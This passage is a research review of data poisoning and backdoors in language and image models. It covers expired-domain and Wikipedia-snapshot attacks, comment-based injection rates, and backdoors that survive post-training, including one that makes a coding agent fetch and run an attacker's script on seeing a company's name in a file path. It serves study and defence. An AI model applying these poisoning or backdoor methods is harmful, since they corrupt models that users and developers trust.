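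A trainer who knows which tool people use to alter their photographs can train a model to resist it right away. Anyone can use Fawkes and LowKey, two such tools, so researchers ran public pictures of faces through them and trained a model to treat the altered and original versions as the same person. An ordinary model failed to recognise 55% to 77% of test pictures of people who used the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else. The retrained model made no more errors on users of the tools than on the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

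Trainers who know nothing about the tools can wait for better models. The first version of Fawkes, which had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, worked only against the model its designers targeted. An update raised the error rate to 100% on a newer target and also worked on several established models, but it failed against two more recent ones. The update also couldn't protect people who had already posted pictures altered with the old version. When half of a person's pictures came from each version, the model that the update targeted had an error rate of only 6%. Posting a single unaltered picture also greatly reduced the protection.

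The size of this advantage depends on the kind of poison. Fawkes and LowKey exploit faults in how current models process pictures, and later models may not have those faults. A false caption works without such a fault because any model that learns from captions will learn the false association, and Carlini and Terzis found larger, more accurate models easier to backdoor. Waiting for better models may therefore help very little against this kind of poison. Using only old data is also less practical for a language model, which needs recent text to answer questions about recent events.

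The adaptive defence needs access to the attacker's tool, as does LightShed, which strips out Nightshade's alterations. A tool meant to protect half a million people's photographs has to be public, but someone planting a backdoor can keep the method secret. The poisoner also needs to fool only one model that somebody uses, while a person hiding from facial recognition has to fool every future system given the pictures.

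An attacker who plants a backdoor can also act after training. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the order of moves reverses when someone alters the input to a finished model, because the developer has already committed to a defence and the attacker can adapt to it. A backdoor attacker can't revise the poison once the developer has collected it, but can try the trigger on the released model and use it only if it works.

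## Can an outsider get data into the training set?

An outsider can get data into some training sets, but the chance that one attempt succeeds ranges from almost certain to practically zero, depending on the route. Someone who buys an abandoned web address listed in an image dataset controls the picture that everyone who later downloads from that address receives, but buying an automated advertisement on a web page adds nothing to the text that crawlers save.

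### Links whose content changes

Maintainers of large collections of captioned pictures often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because the pictures are expensive to store and copyright or privacy law can make them risky to distribute. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack on this arrangement split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

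An attacker can supply images without breaking into anything, because domain names are rented. Once an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve new pictures from the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions or add links to the list.

Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and what it would cost to buy them. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or 75,000 of the 747 million in COYO-700M.

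They also tested whether an attacker could poison a model by controlling the pictures but not the captions. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they looked for pictures whose captions already suited the attack, on domains that cost $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of those pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on the altered copy put the targeted picture in the attacker's class 60% of the time. When the aim was to make an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

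Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.5% of the pictures were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. But a new list can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

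The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, one domain had both a new owner and changed pictures, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, most domains hosted at least one picture that had changed, but none of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious.

The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. The maintainer publishes each picture's hash with its link, and the user's software discards any picture that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely but also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, so a strict check would have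 removed 62% of the pictures still available. Looser fingerprints tolerate resizing, but an attacker can design a picture to match them.

Developers have partly adopted this fix. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. According to its documentation, img2dataset computes a hash for every picture by default, but users are protected only if they turn on a separate option that compares it with the published hash. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper didn't include hashes.

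### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone trains on the page. But developers usually train on scheduled copies of the whole site, called snapshots, and an edit that is live when a snapshot is made stays in it even if a volunteer reverts the page ten minutes later. An attacker can therefore make an edit just before a scheduled snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

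In 2022, snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so researchers could use the time it reached an article in one snapshot to predict when it would reach that article in the next. Their predictions were mostly accurate to within half an hour. They also analysed 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

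Combining the two, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in a snapshot. They counted an edit as included only if it was made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and was still there at the latest such time. They made no edits themselves.

This result gives an inclusion probability p of 6.5% for a single edit, so an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get poison into 250 articles. The paper describes the result as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but that would require editing every article.

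The estimate assumes that Wikipedia doesn't limit the number of edits or ban the attacker's accounts, and Carlini and colleagues expect such measures to keep an attacker well below 6.5%. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, while a persistent attacker could try again after each reversion. The reversion times come from ordinary edits, so they may be a poor guide to how long a subtle false claim would last, or how quickly volunteers would notice thousands of similar edits in one day.

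Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of 35 other language editions, 22 had a higher estimated rate than the English one, and the highest was 25.3%. Snapshots of smaller editions take less time and run more predictably. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because many languages have less other text.

Carlini and colleagues propose two fixes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a single edit at a random time would miss the snapshot for about

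1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both fixes work less well on pages that few people watch.

It is unclear whether Wikipedia has adopted either of them. The researchers notified Wikimedia, which runs the site, and its staff acknowledged the problem. In January 2026, Wikimedia stopped making its mid-month snapshot and began replacing the old files with a new kind of export that it describes as more stable. Its downloads page now offers monthly snapshots and directs users to the new exports. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a twice-monthly one, but doesn't by itself make the timing harder to predict. The 6.5% estimate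 depends on the order and speed of the old process, so it may not apply to the new exports.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from the general web, where an attacker has no published list of links and no timetable for when each page will be collected. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HALFLIFE to estimate how often a comment on someone else's page would end up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. If a page had comments, they replaced them in the stored copy with short questions and answers. They then processed the pages with the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

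The table applies their results to 100,000 pages.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

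The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages whose comments survived extraction. The overall inclusion probability is therefore

p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The introduction to the paper gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

A comment's content made little difference to whether it survived the filters. The filters accept or reject whole pages, and most of the text on a page isn't the attacker's. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed all three filters, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model repeatedly revise the inserted comments in response to the results, but survival didn't significantly improve.

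The choice of page probably matters more. The 0.13% figure is an average over pages drawn at random, including many that the filters would have rejected anyway. An attacker who could recognise pages likely to pass would do better than average.

### How many attempts would 250 documents take?

At p = 0.13%, the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor take about 190,000 attempts, within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that Graf and colleagues give. But their denominator is all pages in the crawl, and nobody can comment on the 96.6% that have no comments. If every attempt is on a page with comments, the chance of inclusion is

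0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 4%,

and 250 documents take only about 6,300 attempts.

Both numbers are too low if some comment sections are closed to outsiders. HALFLIFE counts a page as open to the attacker if it shows signs of a commenting system, whether or not a stranger can post there. Graf and colleagues also found forms that anyone could use without an account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%. That figure is only a rough correction because it must come from a different sample, one with more commented pages than the main sample has pages of any kind.

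| What counts as an attempt | Chance of inclusion | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Any page in the crawl, if all comment sections are open | 0.13% | About 190,000 |
| Any page in the crawl, if 23% of comment sections are open | 0.03% | About 820,000 |
| A page with comments, if all are open | 4% | About 6,300 |
| A page with comments, if 23% are open | 0.9% | About 28,000 |

An attacker who can find the open forms in advance again needs about 6,300 attempts, if every comment stays up. Moderators and spam filters make this unlikely. If they removed nine out of ten comments, the attacker would need about 63,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they didn't measure the real removal rate.

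A crawler also has to visit the page after the attacker comments on it. All the pages in the study were already in the crawl, so the estimate leaves out the chance that a later crawl would miss them. This omission also makes p too high.

An attacker who got 250 comments into the training set might still not create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did so with 250 documents, but those were many times longer, and nobody has shown that the same number of short comments would work.

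An attacker who needs a share of the data has a much harder task. One release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). To poison 0.13% of the pages in a crawl of that size, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which is 3.4% of the crawl, or about 68 million pages.

### Advertisements and other text that crawlers miss

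Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, although advertising networks also let outsiders put text on other people's pages on a huge scale. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them.

Some other crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of the advertising units were in separate frames, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the text of the page. Another 5.6% added text to the page, but the researchers found that it was all topic links generated by Google and stray code, with nothing from advertisers.

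This result covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that the site's owner approves, which may well appear as ordinary text. They considered these too difficult to place in large numbers, but an attacker who needs only 250 documents might not have to place many.

DFRLab found the same technical barrier in a real influence campaign run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media through networks of websites. Common Crawl had indexed many of the sites, but their articles also load through scripts, and the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites don't depend on scripts, and Common Crawl captured their text. DFRLab gave the opening of one of these releases to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta,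 and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds, each into about 300 pages that had already passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

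| Inserted poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
| The same harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A repeated question after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

The paraphrasing model mostly kept a passage's meaning and removed anything that looked like an error. With only the other filters, an attacker would need 6,300 pages with comments to get 250 documents into the training set. Adding paraphrasing would raise that to about 9,700 pages for the company claims and more than 500,000 for gibberish.

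Rewriting therefore works best against the attacks that otherwise need the fewest examples. A meaningless trigger needs few because it is too strange to appear in clean text that would compete with it, but that strangeness also makes it easy for the paraphrasing model to remove. A claim about a company usually survives rewriting, but it needs more examples because it competes with clean text about the company.

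Rewriting protects a model only if the new text replaces the old, because a developer who trains on both still includes the original poison. The test used only one paraphrasing model and one set of instructions, so other methods could preserve more or less of the poison.

### How far this applies to commercial models

HALFLIFE describes one open set of filters, and commercial laboratories rarely publish theirs. These laboratories may run their own crawlers, visit different pages and keep different parts of each page. If a developer removes comment sections before training, the inclusion probability for this route is zero. A developer who wants text in every language might skip the English-language filter, which would raise p from 0.13% to about 0.33% if everything else stayed the same.

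DFRLab's tests on Llama 3.1 give some indirect evidence about a commercial pipeline. Meta filters its training data but doesn't disclose exactly which pages it uses. DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that contained a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, before the model's training data ended. The text therefore very likely passed Meta's filters, though it could have come from a copy on another website.

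The same test failed with articles from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab correctly concludes that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee a place in the training data, but the test doesn't show that Meta excluded those pages. Language models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so a test like this could miss a page that appears only once.

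The RT result also doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions about the subject. A model can complete a familiar text without repeating the text's claims in those answers.

### Campaigns to feed crawlers bad data

Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the way the site lists its pages for crawlers, which makes them easy to find. Even if all 40,000 were in one release of 2 billion items, they would make up 0.002% of it.

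DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly skew" what future models write about subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It couldn't test this on Llama 3.1, because the network published most of the articles after the model's training data ended. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern, but that result is for a meaningless trigger, whereas other text may also cover the network's claims.

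Writers sometimes describe the manipulation of live search as training-data poisoning. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology journalist who published a made-up ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is far too fast for a developer to have collected the page and trained a new model on it, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search.

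Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, openly aims to corrupt AI training data. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted material. According to Red Hot Cyber, they also encourage people to store and spread the material themselves, and don't believe regulation would be effective. A source claimed to The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies, according to Futurism.

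None of these reports describes a measured effect on any model, and Futurism says only that the project could "in theory" cause serious harm if it became large enough. It would probably have to be very large, because Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and attackers usually need a share of the data to do that. Even 0.1% of a 2-billion-page crawl is 2 million pages. Developers who know where the material comes from can block those addresses, and removing duplicates would catch identical copies on other sites.

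TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also considers large commercial models difficult to poison because their developers filter the data. It expects more danger to systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often train on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The same number of poisoned documents would be a larger share of a small dataset, but an outsider would need a way to add documents to it. For example, poison spread across the open web won't reach a model trained only on a hospital's own records.

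## Does the effect survive later training?

Poisoned behaviour can survive post-training almost intact or nearly disappear. In two experiments from 2026, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then post-trained the models on clean data. A backdoor still worked on 93% of test prompts in one experiment, while in the other a preference for one company over another shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

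Ordinary post-training doesn't target planted behaviour, because the developer doesn't know about it. It changes the behaviour only as a side effect of teaching the model something else. Let L be the model's loss on a clean example and A its loss on the attacker's behaviour, so that a low A means the model has learned what the attacker wanted. Training on the clean example moves the parameters a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces L. This changes A by approximately

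−η (∇A · ∇L),

where the gradients ∇A and ∇L give the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, A rises and the behaviour fades. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the behaviour alone. Little in ordinary text contradicts a meaningless trigger, which may be why Souly and colleagues' backdoors faded only slowly under further clean pretraining.

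A planted behaviour can also be present before tests detect it. A base model has learned to continue text but not to answer in chat format, so a test in that format may miss the behaviour. Instruction tuning teaches the model the format, and the behaviour may then appear even though the tuning data are clean.

### Four attacks on chat models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then turned the models into chatbots in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trained them on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them to favour the better of two answers. The poison imitated chats in five public formats, but not the format used in these two stages, which an outsider wouldn't know.

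The group called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect after both stages, and three of the four attacks were persistent. The strongest made the models write gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones. A second backdoor made a model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. It revealed more than a hand-written request for the prompt did in models with more than a billion parameters, but slightly less in the smallest model.

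The third persistent attack had no trigger. It made models favour one product over another, or give the wrong answer to factual comparisons such as which of two mountains is taller. The poison covered 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs, and the models consistently favoured the attacker's choice on questions that weren't in their training data.

The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, produced no consistent increase in unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues at first concluded that safety training had overwritten it, but later revised this explanation because the models couldn't reliably answer such requests coherently even before safety training. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether post-training removes a backdoor that a model has properly learned.

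They tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack. Its effect clearly persisted when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. The next smaller share they tried was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so these results don't show whether a gibberish backdoor planted with 250 documents would last through post-training.

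### Company preferences after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues repeated the preference attack on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three of the same company pairs. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured one company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They compared the probability a model gave to each test answer with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. They then instruction-tuned every model on clean chat and safety data and repeated the test.

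The table gives the increase in preference for the attacker's choice, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

| Model | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
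| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after tuning, and the largest kept about 14%. This is surprising because the larger models had much more pretraining before the same tuning, so tuning was a smaller part of their training.

More poison didn't reliably help the attacker after tuning. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in poison raised the remaining shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. Each score averages 60 test comparisons, so differences this small may be due to chance.

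The wording of the poison mattered little in the base models. The poison in the table labelled its speakers as user and assistant, another version used "Q" and "A", and a third had no labels. At 0.1%, all three shifted the base models by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the unlabelled version, which would be the hardest to filter out, was the least durable of the three in the largest model, where it had no positive effect (−0.3 points). In the smallest model, it had the biggest effect of the three (9.0 points).

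The base results also help show whether a belief shift depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the corpus. Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects on two models, although the larger model's corpus was eleven times the size. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, 0.01% of its corpus, and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000, or 0.001%, and shifted by 11.1 points. With about ten times as many poisoned tokens, the models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points respectively.

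Under the counting model, the effect should be weaker in the larger corpus, which presumably contains more clean text about the same companies. The larger model's size may have offset this, as model size may have in Souly and colleagues' runs. There may also be few web pages that compare these companies directly, in which case the relevant clean data were sparse in both corpora.

Reaching these amounts meant repeating the same texts many times. Forty texts of about 50 tokens each come to 2,000 tokens, but 0.1% of the largest model's corpus is about 52 million tokens, so each text would have appeared roughly 26,000 times. Copies in comments on different pages can survive a filter that removes duplicate pages, but not one that removes repeated passages.

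### A backdoor that appears after tuning

Larger models were easier to attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Post-training on clean data then turned them into agents that carry out command-line tasks. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

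The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such a path could occur in an ordinary request on one of the company's machines, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after training.

The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one run contains the malicious command because, they argue, a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table shows this measure and the success rate for single attempts, both after all post-training and with 0.1% poison. Each figure averages three training runs.

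| Model | File path, at least one hit in 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command about half the time. With the rare string, it did so in fewer than one in fifty attempts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on every attempt, at least one hit in 32 would occur on

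1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the hits must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. An attacker can't count on success with a particular request just by waiting for the agent to repeat it.

The models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of poison, so neither a larger amount nor a larger share can explain the rise in success. But the results varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger.

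The backdoor mostly stayed hidden until supervised fine-tuning. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. One of the three models scored only 1.3% after pretraining, but all three exceeded 83% after fine-tuning. The researchers explain that the base models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. A developer who tested only the base model could have missed the backdoor.

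Tests without the trigger would also have missed the attack. After post-training, the poisoned agents never issued the command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on attack prompts with the trigger removed. The poisoned models also performed about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks. Clean models never issued the command, even with the trigger.

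### Stating a rule and demonstrating a behaviour

The results above come from poisoned documents that explained in prose, in the style of a technical manual or a change log, that the trigger called for the command. The researchers also tried poison that demonstrated the behaviour through invented conversations, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. These conversations resemble the chats that Zhang and colleagues used.

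In the 4-billion-parameter model, demonstrations produced at least one hit in 32 on only 3.2% of file-path prompts, compared with 92.7% for stated rules. With the rare string, they had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean chats can overwrite, while stated rules give the model something like factual knowledge, which it can still use after learning a new format. On this account, the gradients from clean chats would oppose the response pattern more strongly than the knowledge.

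The comparison doesn't isolate this hypothesis from other explanations. The stated rules appeared in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations did survive post-training, but their backdoors triggered simpler behaviour and their models went through different post-training. Defenders who filter for chat transcripts would still miss the more effective kind of poison.

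After fine-tuning, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time on paths that weren't in the poison and 92.2% of the time on paths from the training data. The model had therefore learned to react to the company's name in a path, not just to particular paths.

### How many documents are enough?

At 0.1%, the poison comes to about 500,000 documents. Success fell sharply when the researchers used far fewer documents. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model once at each smaller amount, using rule-stating poison and the rare-string trigger. After post-training, 0.8% of prompts had at least one success in 32 attempts with 50,000 poisoned documents, and 1.4% did with 2,500. The success rate per attempt with 2,500 documents was 0.07%.

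Using fewer documents is probably not more effective, and the researchers attribute the reversal to chance. The comparison with 0.1% poison also exaggerates the fall, because the run they used for that level scored 20.0%, the highest of three runs that averaged 10.5%.

An appendix to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares document counts across model sizes, with each model trained on an amount of text suited to its size (15, 40 or 100 billion tokens). The table combines these results with the two above and shows the share of prompts with at least one hit in 32 after all post-training. Dashes mark combinations the researchers didn't report.

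| Trigger | Documents | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| File path | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| File path | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish, but that number had no effect in any of these runs. The results don't contradict each other, because gibberish is a simpler behaviour and Souly and colleagues measured it without post-training.

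With 50,000 documents, success neither rose nor fell steadily with model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, while models of that size averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Each cell is a single training run, so the table can't show whether the number of poisoned documents required stays constant, rises with corpus size or falls with model size. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable is based mainly on the repeated runs at 0.1%.

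### Why the two studies disagree about size

In Graf and colleagues' study, the preference faded as models grew from 260 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but in the agent study, the backdoor strengthened as models grew from 0.6 to 1.7 billion. These ranges overlap, so the range of model sizes doesn't explain the difference. The amount of poison doesn't explain it either. Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share constant as the corpus grew, so their larger models received more poison, which should have made the preference last longer.

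The difference between the attackers' goals probably matters. The backdoor links a specific input to a specific command, and clean training data are unlikely to contain either. A company preference is a small change in how the model answers ordinary questions. Clean instruction data contain many ordinary answers, so tuning on them is more likely to disturb that preference, even if the data never mention the two companies.

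But the difference in goals can't be the whole explanation, because the preferences Zhang and colleagues planted did persist. They saw no clear effect of model size on that attack and measured it in much the same way as Graf and colleagues. They also used less poison per comparison, about a million tokens for each of 100 pairs, while Graf and colleagues' largest model had 52 million for a single pair. The two groups used different instruction data and training settings, and Zhang and colleagues added DPO. Any of these choices could have affected how much of the preference survived.

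The poison also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 texts for each pair of companies, while the agent study combined 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each and 50 styles, enough for 500,000 different documents. Varied documents may teach an association that holds in more contexts, including the new format introduced in post-training. But Zhang and colleagues also used only 40 training questions per pair, so a lack of variety doesn't always make a preference fade.

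Finally, a weak backdoor could seem more durable than a weak preference because it is easier to detect. Clean agents never issue the malicious commands, so even a handful in 32,000 attempts is noticeable, but a two-point shift in a preference that starts near 50% is hard to distinguish from noise. This difference in detectability doesn't explain the strongest result, because the 4-billion-parameter agent obeyed the file-path trigger in half of all single attempts.

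An experiment that planted both kinds of poison in the same models and gave them the same post-training would separate these explanations. Until someone runs it, it isn't safe to extrapolate either trend to commercial models. The largest model in the two studies had 4 billion parameters, and many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, whose effect on poison is unknown.

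### Secrets that never appear in the data

A backdoor can also be hard to find because its trigger isn't in the corpus. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, without including the full secret in the training data. They intended the method to help dataset owners check whether a model was trained on their data, but warned that attackers could use it too.

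The method uses the same relation between gradients that determines whether clean training erases a behaviour. The researchers took a model they had already trained and computed ∇A, the gradient for learning the secret. They then searched for other text with a gradient ∇P in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(∇A, ∇P) = (∇A · ∇P) / (|∇A| |∇P|).

Training on that text also lowers A, so the model moves towards the secret without seeing it.

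Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to have a detectable effect. The test was whether each token of the secret response ranked among a model's most likely predictions, up to the top 20 out of about 49,000. A clean model would pass for a given token at most 0.04% of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of the observed result arising by chance was about 10^−55, which is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned from the poison. But a token can be among the top 20 predictions without being the one the model writes. Including the secret directly in the training data worked better.

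Larger models were again more sensitive. Poison designed on one size of model also worked on other sizes, and poison designed on the 1.4-billion-parameter model was the most effective against a 135-million-parameter model. An attacker would first need the computing power to train a model. The 2025 version also assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture and the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the conference version, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) assume only that the developer uses a transformer, the standard design for language models.

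Searching the corpus for the complete secret would find nothing, but the poison was easy to catch because it read as a jumble of words and a standard quality classifier rated every piece as low quality. Ordinary post-training data are unlikely to contradict a random secret, which should help it last, but Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) left testing this to future work.

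## Can poisoned data be recognised without labels, and does knowing its source help?

A filter can recognise some poisoned data without labels, but only by relying on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can often make poison that doesn't differ in that way. Knowing who contributed each example also helps, because it limits how much bad contributors can change the result even if nobody can tell which ones are bad, as long as one attacker can't pose as many contributors.

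### What a filter can measure

Most filters score each example and remove the most suspicious, such as the top 5%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested the first five filters in this table on labelled data. The last two come from more recent work.

| What the filter removes | What it assumes | Does it work without labels? |
|---|---|---|
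| Examples far from the average of their class | Poison lies far from typical clean data | Only if clusters replace the classes |
| Examples far from their class average along the line between two classes | Poison is unusual in the direction that separates the classes | Only if clusters replace the classes |
| Examples with a high loss under a model trained on everything | The model can't fit the poison | Yes, if the model predicts parts of its own input |
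| Examples that the main directions of variation describe badly | Clean data vary in a few directions, and poison varies in others | Yes |
| Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned examples are isolated | Yes |
| The smaller of two groups in a model's internal features for one class | Poison forms its own group and is the minority | Only if clusters replace the classes |
| Examples that resemble verified poison more than verified clean data | Undiscovered poison resembles the known poison | Yes, given verified examples |

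Each assumption holds only for some attacks. Random characters have a high loss under a language model, but so do part numbers and text in rare languages. A fluent sentence praising one company over another has an ordinary loss. The loss on poisoned examples also changes during training, and is low by the end if the model has learned the backdoor.

### How much damage can get past a filter

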